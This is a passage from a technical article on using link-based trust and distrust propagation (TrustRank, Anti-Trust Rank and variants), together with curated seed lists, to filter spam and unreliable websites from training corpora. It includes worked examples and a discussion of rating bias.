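A yearly review seems reasonable for good seeds run by established institutions. In NewsWhip's *How NewsGuard monitors 8,000 websites to combat misinformation*, a NewsGuard employee says the company tries to update every rating at least once a year, and sooner when it learns of a change. Threat feeds need a fresh copy every day, which a program can save.

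Between reviews, a program can check each seed site for signs that it has changed hands or purpose, such as a host that no longer responds, a change in domain registration or main language, or sudden links to hundreds of new hosts. A person should look at any seed that shows one of these signs. A lapsed registration should suspend the seed immediately, because someone who buys the expired domain also gets the trust it has collected.

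The reviewer should read pages from the period when the corpus was crawled. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) tested a method that rates a site from a sample of its articles. Giving newer articles more weight cut mismatches with Media Bias/Fact Check from 9 to 4. In the sample from cbssports.com, 16 of 18 articles were factual, and the two weaker ones dated from 2016. Giving those two less weight raised the site from "mostly factual" to "high", which matched the existing rating. For a corpus built from 2016 crawls, the 2016 articles should count most.

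Owners also need a way to object. NewsGuard states in its *Report March 2026* (2026) that it asks publishers for comment before it publishes any rating or update in which they fail a criterion. According to the NewsWhip interview, 1,800 sites improved their practices after an assessment. The owner of a site that a training filter rejects gets no such warning and will probably never find out. A developer could publish the seed list and blacklist with the reasons and a contact address. When an appeal succeeds or a blacklist entry expires, the site should go back to having no label, and it should become a good seed only after someone has reviewed it as one.

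Each corpus should come with frozen copies of the lists and the graph that produced its scores. Without them, a developer who discovers a bad seed can't work out which documents it let in. *Best practices* recommends a similar approach to researchers. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which measures the quality of news links on social media, follows it by using a NewsGuard snapshot from the same period as its posts.

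Any change to the seeds requires recomputing the scores. TrustRank divides a fixed total score among the seeds, so removing one of 178 gives each of the others about 0.6% more and slightly shifts every host's score. This is another reason to set thresholds by rank. Before rebuilding a corpus, it helps to list the hosts that have crossed the threshold and read a few pages from the largest ones.

### Who should choose the seeds

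A seed list lets a few people's judgement influence the treatment of millions of sites they have never seen. So far, the dispute over such judgements has centred on news ratings, particularly NewsGuard's. American conservatives accuse the company of bias against their side. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), the press release for the study by Lühring and colleagues, mentions regulators in the second Trump administration and Republicans in Congress among the critics.

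Right-leaning sources average 26.4 out of 100, against 60.6 for left-leaning sources, according to the online summary of *Best practices*, although only a third of the sources have a political label. The gap could come from biased raters or from a real difference in how the sites work.

Lühring and colleagues favour the second explanation. They attribute the low scores to small partisan sites that lack editorial standards and don't disclose enough about themselves. They checked sources in the United States, Britain and Germany by hand and found that the database misses almost no news site with substantial traffic, and that the missing ones don't lean in one political direction. This is good evidence that NewsGuard doesn't single out conservative sites for low scores.

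In *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard defends its ratings by saying that its criteria concern journalistic practice, not politics, that its analysts sign a pledge of nonpartisanship, and that several of them review each rating. Critics could reply that the choice of criteria is itself a judgement. Four of the nine criteria concern transparency, so a site can raise its score by explaining more about itself without changing its articles. Rewarding such disclosure may be fair to readers, but it has little bearing on what a model learns from the text.

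Agreement between raters is the other main defence. Lin and colleagues compared pairs of sources that had rated the same domains and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.86, with 1 being perfect agreement. They took this as evidence that the differences between sites are real. The sources aren't fully independent, since Iffy takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias shared by all the raters would remain in the merged score.

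Ad Fontes Media offers a partial check on shared political bias, because at least three analysts, balanced between left, right and centre, rate each article. It scores partisan sites on both sides higher than the fact-checkers do. Breitbart, on the right, got 0.51 from Ad Fontes and 0.18 from the fact-checkers, and Common Dreams, on the left, got 0.60 and 0.03. But Ad Fontes and the fact-checkers both put the *New York Times* well above either site. *Friends as Sensors* also cites research in which ordinary people's ratings of news sources tracked those of professional fact-checkers. The ranking of the sites seems much less open to dispute than where to draw the line between good and bad.

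The choice of cut-off can matter a great deal. NewsGuard warns about sites that score below 60, and Fox News scored 57 in the data Lin and colleagues used. Its merged score in their work was 0.53, just above the cut-off of 0.5162 that Williams and colleagues chose for "reliable". According to the summary of *Best practices*, the German tabloid *Bild* crossed NewsGuard's cut-off between two versions of the database. That change accounted for almost all of an apparent doubling in the share of untrustworthy links posted by politicians from the AfD, a right-wing German party.

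A developer can avoid this problem by taking good seeds only from the top of the ratings and bad seeds only from the bottom, then using links to score the sites in between. TrustRank's formula also accepts any division of the starting score among the seeds, so a site rated 0.95 could receive a larger share than a site rated 0.80.

Reviewers also disagree about which sites are spam, though that question seems less political. Castillo and Davison report agreement of 0.45 in one study and 0.56 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer called half the sites spam, they would agree on about 73% of sites in the first study and 78% in the second. Castillo and Davison also warn that a spam site isn't always a poor one. In 2006 Google temporarily removed bmw.de from its index for deceptive redirects, although the site's content was legitimate. Someone choosing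 seeds for training text might reasonably keep it.

Cultural bias is harder to measure because it shows up mostly as missing sites. About 76% of the sources in NewsGuard's database are American, according to slides by Luehring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*. The TrustRank reviewer couldn't judge 43 of his 1,000 test sites, most of them East Asian, because they had no English translation. Seeds chosen this way would place nearly all the initial trust in English-language institutions, and trust propagation is biased towards the large communities around the seeds. Topical TrustRank, a variant that uses separate seeds for each topic, reduces this effect. A developer could do the same for each language, but would need reviewers who can read the sites.

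Lists based on public opinion have their own bias. Science Feedback gives its top rating to news outlets that at least half of survey respondents trust and fewer than a quarter distrust. This measures reputation, which may have little to do with accuracy in a country where the government controls the press.

A developer can measure how much the choice of reviewers matters by asking two groups with different politics or nationalities to pick seeds separately, scoring the graph from each list, and counting the documents that only one list would keep. If the count is small, the choice has little effect on the corpus. If it is large, people can read a sample of the disputed documents, which is much less work than agreeing on what makes a site trustworthy.

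## Spreading trust from good sites

A developer with a list of good seeds still needs a rule for using it to score every other host. Gyöngyi and colleagues worked through simpler rules before they reached TrustRank, and the faults in those rules explain the form of the final formula.

Ideally, a trust score would be the probability that a page is good. If 100 pages each had a score of 0.7, a reviewer who checked them all would find about 70 good ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues consider this very hard to achieve, so they also accept a weaker goal, which is that pages with higher scores should be more likely to be good. That is enough for a filter, which only has to rank hosts and drop the lowest.

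### Trust within a few links

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tests its rules on an imaginary web of seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. Page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to pages 3 and 4, and page 3 links back to page 2. Page 4 links to page 5, which is the only link from a good page to a bad one. Page 5 links to pages 6 and 7, page 6 links to page 3, and page 7 links to nothing.

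Suppose a reviewer approves pages 1 and 3 and rejects page 6. The simplest rule gives full trust, a score of 1, to every page within M links of an approved page, as long as the path avoids rejected pages. Other unchecked pages get 1/2, meaning their quality is unknown. In the table, precision is the share of fully trusted pages that are good, and recall is the share of good pages that are fully trusted.

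| Links allowed (M) | Unchecked pages that gain full trust | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The rule makes no mistakes when M is two, but when M is three, spam page 5 gets the same score as the seeds. On the real web, nobody knows where the first mistaken link is, so nobody can set M to stop just before it. The number of sites reached also grows quickly with M. If every site links to 50 others, three links can lead to 125,000 sites, and one mistaken link along the way gives a spam site the full score.

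### Dampening and splitting

The example suggests we should be less sure of a page the further it is from a seed. Gyöngyi and colleagues propose two ways to reduce trust as it passes from page to page.

The first is dampening, which multiplies trust by a factor β below 1 at every link. If β is 0.85, a page one link from a seed gets 0.85, a page two links away gets 0.72 and a page three links away gets 0.61.

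The second is splitting, which divides a page's trust evenly among its outgoing links, as PageRank does with rank. Gyöngyi and colleagues reason that people choose links less carefully the more of them they add, so a page with hundreds of links is likely to include a few bad ones. In their example, one seed links to two pages and gives each 1/2, and another links to three pages and gives each 1/3. A page that both seeds link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, so links from several good sites add up. Dampening by 0.85 as well reduces the 5/6 to 0.71.

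On the real web, splitting reduces trust far more than dampening does. In Common Crawl's host graph for May to July 2026, hosts that link to others have an average of about 59 outgoing links. After two links between hosts with that many outgoing links, dampening alone leaves 72% of the trust, while splitting alone leaves about 0.03% (1/59²). A host's score therefore depends less on its distance from a seed than on how many outgoing links the hosts linking to it have.

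The reasoning behind splitting a site's trust among its links doesn't fit every site. A well-edited encyclopedia may link to a million hosts and check them better than a blogger who links to five, but each of the million gets only a millionth of the encyclopedia's trust.

### The TrustRank formula

TrustRank combines the two ideas in one equation:

t = α · T · t + (1 − α) · d

Here t is the list of trust scores, one for each page. T is a table with a row and a column for every page. The entry in row p and column q is 1/outlinks(q) if page q links to page p, and 0 if it doesn't, so multiplying by T does the splitting. The decay factor α, 0.85 in the paper, does the dampening. The list d says where trust starts. It has 1/n for each of the n good seeds and 0 for every other page, so its entries add up to 1. For a single page p, the equation becomes:

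t(p) = α · Σ t(q)/outlinks(q) + (1 − α) · d(p)

As in PageRank, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, but d(p) replaces 1/N. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose this form partly so they could run existing PageRank programs with minor changes.

Substituting the right-hand side into itself again and again gives a sum:

t = (1 − α) · (d + α·T·d + α²·T²·d + α³·T³·d + …)

Each term holds the trust that has travelled a given number of links. If no trust is lost at dead ends, 15% stays at the seeds, 12.75% has travelled one link, 10.8% has travelled two, and 56% has travelled four links or fewer. The formula works without a hard limit like M because each further link adds less than the one before.

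### Seven pages and two errors

To choose seeds in the seven-page web, Gyöngyi and colleagues rank the pages by inverse PageRank and have a reviewer check the top three, pages 2, 4 and 5. The reviewer approves pages 2 and 4 and rejects page 5. Pages 2 and 4 therefore each have 1/2 in d, so each receives a fixed 0.15 × 1/2 = 0.075 in every round.

The program starts with t equal to d and applies the formula repeatedly. After one round, spam page 5 has the highest score in the graph, 0.425, because page 4 started with half of all the trust and passes it along a single link. After 20 rounds, the scores have settled.

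| Page | Kind | Pages that link to it | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | none | 0 |
| 2 | good, seed | 1, 3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | good | 2, 6 | 0.12 |
| 4 | good, seed | 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | spam | 4 | 0.13 |
| 6 | spam | 5 | 0.05 |
| 7 | spam | 5 | 0.05 |

Using unrounded scores, the formula checks out for any row:

t(4) = 0.85 × 0.179/2 + 0.075 = 0.151

t(5) = 0.85 × 0.151 = 0.128

t(3) = 0.85 × (0.179/2 + 0.055) = 0.123

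The seeds still rank highest, although neither scores close to 1. Page 2 ranks above page 4 because page 3 links back to page 2. Two of the three spam pages are near the bottom.

But good page 1 gets nothing, because no page links to it and it isn't a seed.

Spam page 5 scores higher than good page 3 because of one mistaken link from page 4. That is page 4's only link, so page 5 gets all the trust that page 4 can pass on, while pages 3 and 4 split the trust from page 2. If page 4 also linked to nine pages outside this little web, page 5's score would fall to about 0.01 and page 3's would be about 0.06. More than a third of page 3's score comes from a link from spam page 6, so spam can raise the scores of good pages as well.

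The reviewer had already rejected page 5, but TrustRank does not use that information. A rejected page gets the same 0 in d as an unreviewed page, and it can still collect trust through links. The earlier rule at least did not pass trust through rejected pages. A developer who knows of some bad sites can delete them from the graph before computing the scores, so that they neither receive trust nor pass it on.

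The scores also add up to 0.69 instead of 1, because page 7 links to nothing and can't pass its trust on. In each round, the seeds' allowances add 0.15 to the graph. Dampening removes 15% of the total, and page 7 loses another 0.85 × 0.055 = 0.046. The total S stops changing when what comes in equals what goes out:

0.15 = 0.15 × S + 0.046, so S ≈ 0.69

The loss should be much bigger in Common Crawl's graphs, where about three-quarters of hosts have no outgoing links. The loss doesn't affect the ranking, because returning the lost trust to the seeds would multiply every score here by 1.45. A developer should switch off the usual PageRank practice of spreading lost trust over all pages, because that would give some trust to every spam site in the graph.

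### The test on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues then ran the formula on their AltaVista graph, which covered several billion pages indexed by August 2003. They gave their 178 seeds equal shares of trust and ran 20 rounds with α at 0.85.

To check the scores, they needed a sample of sites that somebody had judged. A simple random sample would have been mostly tiny sites that hardly anyone visits, so they sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The first bucket had 86 sites, the second had 665 and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each bucket.

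Of these 1,000 sites, 252 were unusable. Some were dead or the reviewer couldn't read them, 56 were empty, and 35 were duplicates of sites better known under another name. Another 22 hosted personal pages by so many people that the reviewer couldn't call the whole site good or bad. A corpus builder can't exclude that last group as easily, because such sites may hold a great deal of text.

That left 748 sites, 613 good and 135 spam. "Good" here meant only that a site wasn't trying to deceive search engines. Thirteen of the good sites were targets for banner advertisements and had no useful content.

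They cut the TrustRank list into buckets of the same sizes as the PageRank ones. The top five TrustRank buckets contained almost no spam. In the PageRank list, spam made up nearly 20% of the second bucket and half of the ninth and tenth. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell seven buckets on average under TrustRank, while good sites mostly kept their places. This is a very good result for a search engine, where the top of the list matters most.

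They also measured pairwise orderedness, the share of all pairs of sites in which no spam site ties with or outscores a good one. TrustRank scored about 0.95 on the 500 sample sites with the highest PageRank, and it beat PageRank throughout. Counting pairs of two good or two spam sites as correct inflates this score. Only about 30% of pairs in the whole sample have one site of each kind, so a method that got all of them wrong would still score 0.70. If the top 500 sites have a similar mix, TrustRank got about one in six of the mixed pairs wrong.

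### TrustRank as a filter

A developer who wants a filter has to pick a cut-off and drop everything below it. Gyöngyi and colleagues report precision and recall for each possible cut-off. For a filter that keeps the top ten buckets, precision is 0.86 and recall is 0.55. These figures translate into numbers of sites:

| | Good sites | Spam sites | Share that is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 613 | 135 | 18% |
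| Kept | about 337 | about 55 | 14% |
| Dropped | about 276 | about 80 | 22% |

The filter removes 59% of the spam, but also 45% of the good sites. More than three-quarters of the sites it removes are good, and the set it keeps is only slightly cleaner than the original sample. A stricter cut-off would leave purer text but much less of it. The scores identify a small group of very safe sites well, but are much worse at separating good from bad among the rest.

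These percentages apply to the sample and would differ for the whole web. Each sampled site from the first bucket represents about two real sites, while each one from the last bucket represents 100,000. Lower buckets hold more sites, so the top ten must contain less than half of all sites, and the filter would probably drop well over 45% of the good sites. The share of text lost might be smaller, since popular sites tend to have more pages.

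The author who had chosen the seeds also judged all the sample sites. Only five of the sample sites were among the 1,250 candidates he had already reviewed, so the test didn't simply repeat his earlier decisions. But if he misjudged a certain kind of site, he would have made the same mistake in choosing the seeds and judging the sample, and the results wouldn't show it. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and say they couldn't find a search company expert who could spare weeks for the work.

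### Sites that nobody links to

In the AltaVista graph, 13,197,046 sites (43%) were unreferenced, which means no other site linked to them. Unless such a site is a seed, its trust score is zero, like page 1's in the small example. The score therefore can't separate good unreferenced sites from bad ones.

Gyöngyi and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem for search. Unreferenced sites also have the lowest possible PageRank, so they appear far down the results, where few people see them.

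The problem is serious for a training corpus because a local historian's site that nobody has linked to may contain text that exists nowhere else. Dropping every site with zero trust would remove the historian's site. But if the developer keeps all such sites, spammers can get past the filter by having no incoming links, as long as the crawler still finds their pages.

Choosing more seeds doesn't solve the problem, and sites with incoming links can also end up with zero trust. Wu, Goel and Davison computed trust scores in *Topical TrustRank* (2006) for a crawl of about 65 million pages from January 2001, starting from 194,000 seed pages listed in the Open Directory. About 80% of the pages received no trust. They used a page graph, in which every page needs its own path from a seed, so a host graph should do better.

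The share of unreferenced hosts in a current Common Crawl graph may be quite different, and a developer can count them in one pass over the list of links. Zero trust should mean that the links provide no evidence about a host, so it is sensible to judge such hosts by their text, with a quality classifier and perhaps a stricter threshold than for hosts that received trust.

### Separate trust for each topic

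Where trust does reach, it favours the subjects with the most seeds. Wu and colleagues show this with a little algebra. Divide the m seeds into topics, with m₁ seeds in the first, m₂ in the second and so on, and compute trust separately from each group to get the scores t₁, t₂ and so on. The ordinary TrustRank score is then their weighted average:

t = (m₁·t₁ + m₂·t₂ + …)/m

A topic with ten times as many seeds counts ten times as much. Spammers also have more reason to target popular topics, so the trust that leaks to spammers probably comes from the topics with the most seeds.

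Topical TrustRank addresses this by adding the separate topic scores without the weights. In the paper's eight-page example, one topic has a single seed and another has two. Page 3 is one link from the first topic's seed, and page 6, the assumed spam page, is two links from the seeds of both topics. TrustRank gives page 6 a score of 0.085 and page 3 only 0.060. Adding the topic scores instead gives 0.173 for page 3 and 0.152 for page 6, so the good page ranks higher.

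The idea was tested on about 350,000 Swiss sites from a search engine that had labelled 3,589 of them as spam. A Swiss web directory with 20 topics supplied 20,005 seeds. The test counted how many labelled spam sites fell in the top ten of the 20 buckets.

| Method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds split at random into 20 groups (average of ten tries) | 55 |
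| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with all refinements | 33 |

All ten random splits did worse than the real topics, with results from 46 to 74, which shows that the topics themselves help. Three refinements together left 43.1% less spam in the top buckets than TrustRank: using 326 narrower topics, dropping the lower-scoring half of the seeds in each one, and giving more weight to popular seeds and topics. But in plain TrustRank, giving popular seeds more weight raised the number of spam sites from 58 to 63.

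Wu and colleagues found 95 labelled spam sites among the seeds, but TrustRank still beat PageRank by a wide margin. This fits the claim that a large seed set can work well even if it contains a little spam.

The 43.1% is less useful to a corpus builder than it sounds, because PageRank had already put all but 90 of the 3,589 spam sites below the top ten buckets. Across the whole list, spam sites moved down a total of 4,537 buckets with TrustRank and 4,617 with the best topical version, which is almost the same. The topical method clears spam from the top of the list, while a filter for training text usually makes its cut much lower down. The Swiss test also didn't measure how many good sites lost their places.

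The 2001 crawl gives some idea of that loss. Wu and colleagues checked 148 pages that TrustRank had put in a lower bucket than PageRank had, and found that 30 (20%) were spam. For Topical TrustRank, 50 of 164 (30%) were spam. Only 16 of 500 pages drawn from all the buckets were spam, so falling in the ranking is a real warning sign, but at least two-thirds of the demoted pages they checked were not spam.

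Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights also increase spam in small communities, because each seed there passes on a bigger share of trust. The same would happen to a developer who used separate seeds for each language and then added up the scores. A language with 20 seeds would count as much as English with 20,000, and a single poor seed could do a lot of harm. It seems safer to keep the scores separate and apply a cut-off by rank within each language.

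### Distance from good sites in Google's ranking

Computing trust for 326 topics means running the program 326 times. Google's *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2018), a patent that continues an application from October 2006, describes a method intended to work with many seeds. The method gives every link a length, based on properties of the link and the pages it joins, and finds the shortest path from the seeds to each page. A page's score depends on its distance from the k-th closest seed, where k is more than 1 and less than the number of seeds.

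Suppose k is 3 and a page is at distances 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 from five seeds. Its score uses the third-shortest distance, which is 5. A spammer who buys a link from one seed gets a distance of 1 from that seed but still needs short paths from two others. That is harder than getting one link, though less so if the seeds link to one another. Distances also don't add up as shares of trust do, so ten thousand links from junk pages don't help the spammer unless one of them shortens a path.

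A patent doesn't prove that a company uses the method, but the U.S. Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google produced better evidence. *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains the department's notes of a conversation with Hyung-Jin Kim, who started Google's page quality team. According to the notes, PageRank is a signal "relating to distance from a known good source" and an input to Google's quality score. The notes also describe that score as largely fixed and dependent mostly on the site rather than the search query, which makes it similar to the host score that a corpus filter needs. Kim's team began work around 2008, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic.

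Another exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice lists PageRank as still a factor in Google's quality signals. Search Engine Land's *Unpacking Google's massive search documentation leak* also reports a "nearest seed" version of PageRank in leaked Google documents, but it warns that nobody outside Google knows how much weight each listed signal gets.

So Google very probably uses distance from trusted sites in some form. It is less clear whether Google uses the patented method, because Kim's notes don't explain how it measures the distance or chooses the good sources. The remedies ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quotes Kim's description but also explains PageRank in the traditional way, by the number and importance of the links to a page. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors its spam scores but let it withhold its quality measures,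 so outsiders can't check how well the distance signal works.

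## Spreading distrust from known bad sites, and combining the two

Blocking a known spam site does not block the other sites its owner runs. Distrust propagation looks for those sites by starting from bad seeds and spreading distrust to the sites that link to them, which is the opposite direction from trust.

### Why distrust runs backwards

Castillo and Davison argue that a site should be blamed only for its outgoing links, because its owner decides what it links to but can't control who links to it. A newspaper has done nothing wrong if a casino spam site links to it, but a blogger whose blog links to the casino site either added the link or failed to stop someone else from adding it. Search engine optimisers, who try to raise sites in search results, call a score based on this idea BadRank.

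Links between real spam pages fit this reasoning well. Whang, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Anti-TrustRank with Qualified Site-level Seeds for Link-based Web Spam Detection*, studied two samples of the web graph of NAVER, the South Korean search engine. Ten people labelled the pages by hand over about three months. In the first sample, of 856,404 pages, 99% of the links to spam pages came from other spam pages. If the labels had been shuffled at random, the figure would have been about 6%. Following links forwards from spam would have worked much less well, because a quarter of the links on spam pages led to normal pages.

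### The formula on five sites

Vijay Krishnan and Rashmi Raj of Stanford University introduced Anti-Trust Rank in a short paper in the proceedings *SIGIR 2006 Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Davison, Najork and Converse, 2006). Their method reverses every link and runs PageRank with all the starting score on the bad seeds:

a(p) = α · Σ a(q)/inlinks(q) + (1 − α) · b(p)

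Here a(p) is the distrust score of site p. This is the inverse PageRank formula used to find good seeds, so the sum again runs over every site q that p links to. Only the allowance b(p) differs. It is 1/m for each of the m bad seeds and 0 for every other site.

Suppose site 1 is a known spam site and the only seed. It exchanges links with site 2, a spam site that nobody has listed, and site 2 also links to site 5, a newspaper. Site 3 is a forum where a spammer has posted a link to site 1. Site 4 is a blog that links to the forum. Two sites link to site 1, so each receives half of the distrust it passes back:

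a(1) = 0.85 × a(2) + 0.15

a(2) = 0.85 × a(1)/2

a(3) = 0.85 × a(1)/2

a(4) = 0.85 × a(3)

Substituting the second line into the first gives a(1) = 0.15/(1 − 0.36125) ≈ 0.235, and the rest follow.

| Site | Kind | Links to | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam, seed | 2 | 0.235 |
| 2 | spam, unlisted | 1, 5 | 0.100 |
| 3 | forum | 1 | 0.100 |
| 4 | blog | 3 | 0.085 |
| 5 | newspaper | none | 0 |

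The formula flags the unlisted spam site but not the newspaper. But it gives the forum the same score as the spam site, and the blog scores nearly as badly, although its owner only linked to a forum.

The forum's score would stay at 0.100 if it also linked to a thousand good sites, because the sum counts only the blame from bad links. Large sites therefore tend to collect more distrust, since they have more links. A developer can correct for this by also computing the share of a site's links that go to blacklisted hosts.

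### The test on British pages

Krishnan and Raj ran the method on a 2002 crawl of the .uk domain with 18.5 million pages and about 300 million links. Checking the results by hand would have taken too long, so they treated a page as spam if its address contained a word such as "viagra" or "casino". This flagged 52,285 pages, or 0.28% of the crawl.

They used the 40 flagged pages with the highest PageRank as seeds and confirmed by hand that all were spam. Many pages can reach a page with high PageRank in a few clicks, so distrust moving backwards along links from it spreads widely. They then ranked all pages by distrust and counted the flagged ones at the top.

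| Pages taken from the top | Flagged as spam | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 39 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 253 | 25.3% |
| 10,000 | about 1,231 | 12.31% |
| 100,000 | about 1,721 | 1.721% |

With only 40 seeds, the top 1,000 pages had about 90 times the spam rate of the whole crawl. The rate fell quickly further down the list. The 90,000 pages after the first 10,000 added only about 490 flagged pages, roughly twice as many as a random sample of that size would contain. The whole list of 100,000 contained 3.3% of the flagged spam.

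The true precision was probably higher, since many spam pages have ordinary-looking addresses. But the experiment used the same address words to choose the seeds and to count successes. If a seed's host name contained "casino", every other page on that host that linked to the seed would count as a discovery. A developer working with a host graph would catch those pages with the blacklist alone.

Precision was much higher when Krishnan and Raj used 80 or 120 seeds. Anti-Trust Rank also beat TrustRank run from 40 good seeds, which they tested by counting spam among the least trusted pages. The spam Anti-Trust Rank found had more than six times the average PageRank of the spam TrustRank found, which matters more to a search engine than to a corpus builder.

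In the later test on NAVER's pages, which used human labels, better seeds mainly helped the method find more spam. Whang and colleagues counted a page as spam if it had any distrust at all. When the seeds were the spam people found among 10,000 pages chosen by PageRank, precision was 95.1% and recall was 34.1%. When a classifier trained on the link patterns of about a tenth of the sites chose which sites people examined, precision was 97.4% and recall was 82.1%.

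They also sped up the calculation by updating only pages whose scores still needed to change. On a graph of 556 million pages, this took 163 minutes on 64 machines, while the standard method took more than 2,116 minutes.

### What each score can find

High trust is good evidence that a site is clean, but low trust is only weak evidence that it is spam, as the AltaVista test of TrustRank showed. In the NAVER test, almost every page had zero trust, so treating those pages as spam gave a recall of about 99.9% but a precision of only about 8%.

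A high distrust score is useful for finding link farms, groups of sites that link heavily to one another to raise their search rankings. A low distrust score is again weak evidence, because a bad site gets no distrust if it links only to newspapers and encyclopedias, or to nothing at all. A distrust score is therefore unlikely to flag a single well-written site where someone has planted false text.

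A site with no path from a good seed and no path to a bad one scores zero for both trust and distrust. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, a study of networks in which people rate one another, Guha, Kumar and colleagues ask whether a trust score of zero means distrust or "no opinion". A corpus filter should treat it as "no opinion" and judge the site by its text, as with unreferenced sites.

### Blaming the wrong site

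Normal sites often link to spam, as the forum does in the five-site example. In a graph of whole sites that Whang and colleagues built from their first NAVER sample, 79% of the links into spam sites came from normal sites, about one and a half times as many as chance would produce. A developer who spread distrust through this graph would mostly assign it to normal sites.

At page level, 121,397 of the 122,602 links from normal sites to spam sites (99%) came from spam pages on the normal sites. Spammers had either posted messages on many open sites or broken into sites and added pages.

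Distrust can also reach a good site in ways its owner could hardly prevent. Spammers buy expired domains, so an old article's link to a charity may now lead to a casino. Fact-checkers link to the false stories they correct. Criminals put many phishing pages on hacked sites, so using a phishing feed as bad seeds would spread distrust to every site that links to the victims.

Stopping distrust after one link prevents some of this. Castillo and Davison report that Guha and colleagues found trust worked well over many steps, but distrust worked best over one. A reason to distrust one site is a much weaker reason to distrust another three links away. With a one-step limit, the blog in the example would no longer be distrusted, but the forum still would be.

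Castillo and Davison describe another rule, from Metaxas and DeStefano, that would clear both the forum and the blog. It follows links backwards from a spam site for a few levels, then labels as spam only the sites that can reach the spam site and be reached from it. Sites 1 and 2 link to each other, so both count as spam, but no path leads from site 1 to the forum or the blog. The rule would wrongly label the forum as spam if the spammer also linked to it, which is easy to do, so it works better as a first check than as a defence.

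### Diluting distrust

Because the formula divides a bad site's distrust by its number of incoming links, the spammer can reduce the amount each accomplice receives by adding more links. Suppose a blacklisted site has a distrust score of 0.01 and ten accomplices link to it. Each receives 0.85 × 0.01/10 = 0.00085. The spammer then creates 9,990 dummy sites that also link to the blacklisted site, for a total of 10,000. Now each accomplice receives 0.85 × 0.01/10,000 = 0.00000085, a thousandth of the earlier amount. The dummies receive 99.9% of the distrust, but the spammer doesn't need them to survive filtering.

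In a host graph the dummies are free, while in a domain graph 9,990 registrations would come to about $100,000 at $10 each.

Other ways of dividing the score make dilution harder. Wu, Goel and Davison tried several for both trust and distrust, according to a summary of their paper by Finin, Kagal and Olmedilla in *Report on the Models of Trust for the Web Workshop (MTW'06)*. Castillo and Davison list the option of dividing by the logarithm of the number of links. Going from 10 links to 10,000 then cuts each share by a factor of four instead of a thousand.

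Another option is not to divide the scores at all. Summing undivided scores would make them grow uncontrollably inside a link farm, so each site can instead take the largest score it receives. A site's distrust is then 0.85 raised to the number of links on the shortest path to a bad seed, no matter how many dummies there are.

Undivided distrust penalizes innocent sites much more, though. If a spammer posts links on 10,000 forums, dividing by incoming links gives each forum almost no distrust, while the undivided rule gives each one 85% of the seed's score. But division also helps the spammer hide accomplices, and no setting of the formula separates them from the innocent forums. A developer could use the undivided rule to list sites for further checks, but should not drop sites on that basis alone.

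### Subtracting distrust from trust

Wu, Goel and Davison combined the two scores in the simplest way:

combined score = 0.1 × trust − 0.9 × distrust

A site needs more than nine times as much trust as distrust to get a positive score. A site with no links to or from any seed scores zero, so it ranks above a well-known forum with trust of 0.0008 and distrust of 0.0001, which scores −0.00001. This severity may be sensible for a search engine trying to clear spam from the first page of results, but in a training corpus it ranks sites with no link evidence above sites with a good deal of evidence in their favour.

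In *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2011) compared this rule with others on two collections. On 114,529 British hosts from 2007, the rule moved spam further down the ranking than TrustRank did, and slightly further than their own method. On ClueWeb09, a collection of 428 million English pages, it beat TrustRank in the top eight of 20 buckets but did worse in the next four, where it moved spam up the ranking.

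### Treating good and bad targets differently

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, Trust-Distrust Rank, computes both scores together and lets each limit the other. Every site p has a weight based on its scores from the previous round:

w(p) = β · t(p) / (β · t(p) + (1 − β) · d(p))

t(p) = α · w(p) · Σ t(q)/outlinks(q) + (1 − α) · s(p)

d(p) = α · (1 − w(p)) · Σ d(q)/inlinks(q) + (1 − α) · b(p)

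The trust sum runs over the sites that link to p, and the distrust sum over the sites p links to. The last terms are the allowances for the good and bad seeds. With β = 0.5, a site that has trust of 0.03 and distrust of 0.01 has a weight of 0.75, so it takes in three-quarters of the trust that reaches it and one-quarter of the distrust. If both scores are zero, the site takes in all the trust and distrust that reach it. Setting β to 1 gives TrustRank, and setting it to 0 gives Anti-Trust Rank.

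Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gain with an eight-page example, in which four pages are good and four are in a link farm. Pages 1 and 2 are the good seeds, and pages 5 and 7 are the bad seeds.

| Page | Kind | TrustRank | Anti-Trust Rank | Joint trust | Joint distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good, seed | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.166 | 0.000 |
| 2 | good, seed | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.366 | 0.019 |
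| 3 | good | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.152 | 0.028 |
| 4 | good | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.148 | 0.065 |
| 5 | bad, seed | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.231 |
| 6 | bad | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.088 | 0.297 |
| 7 | bad, seed | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.021 | 0.259 |
| 8 | bad | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.102 |

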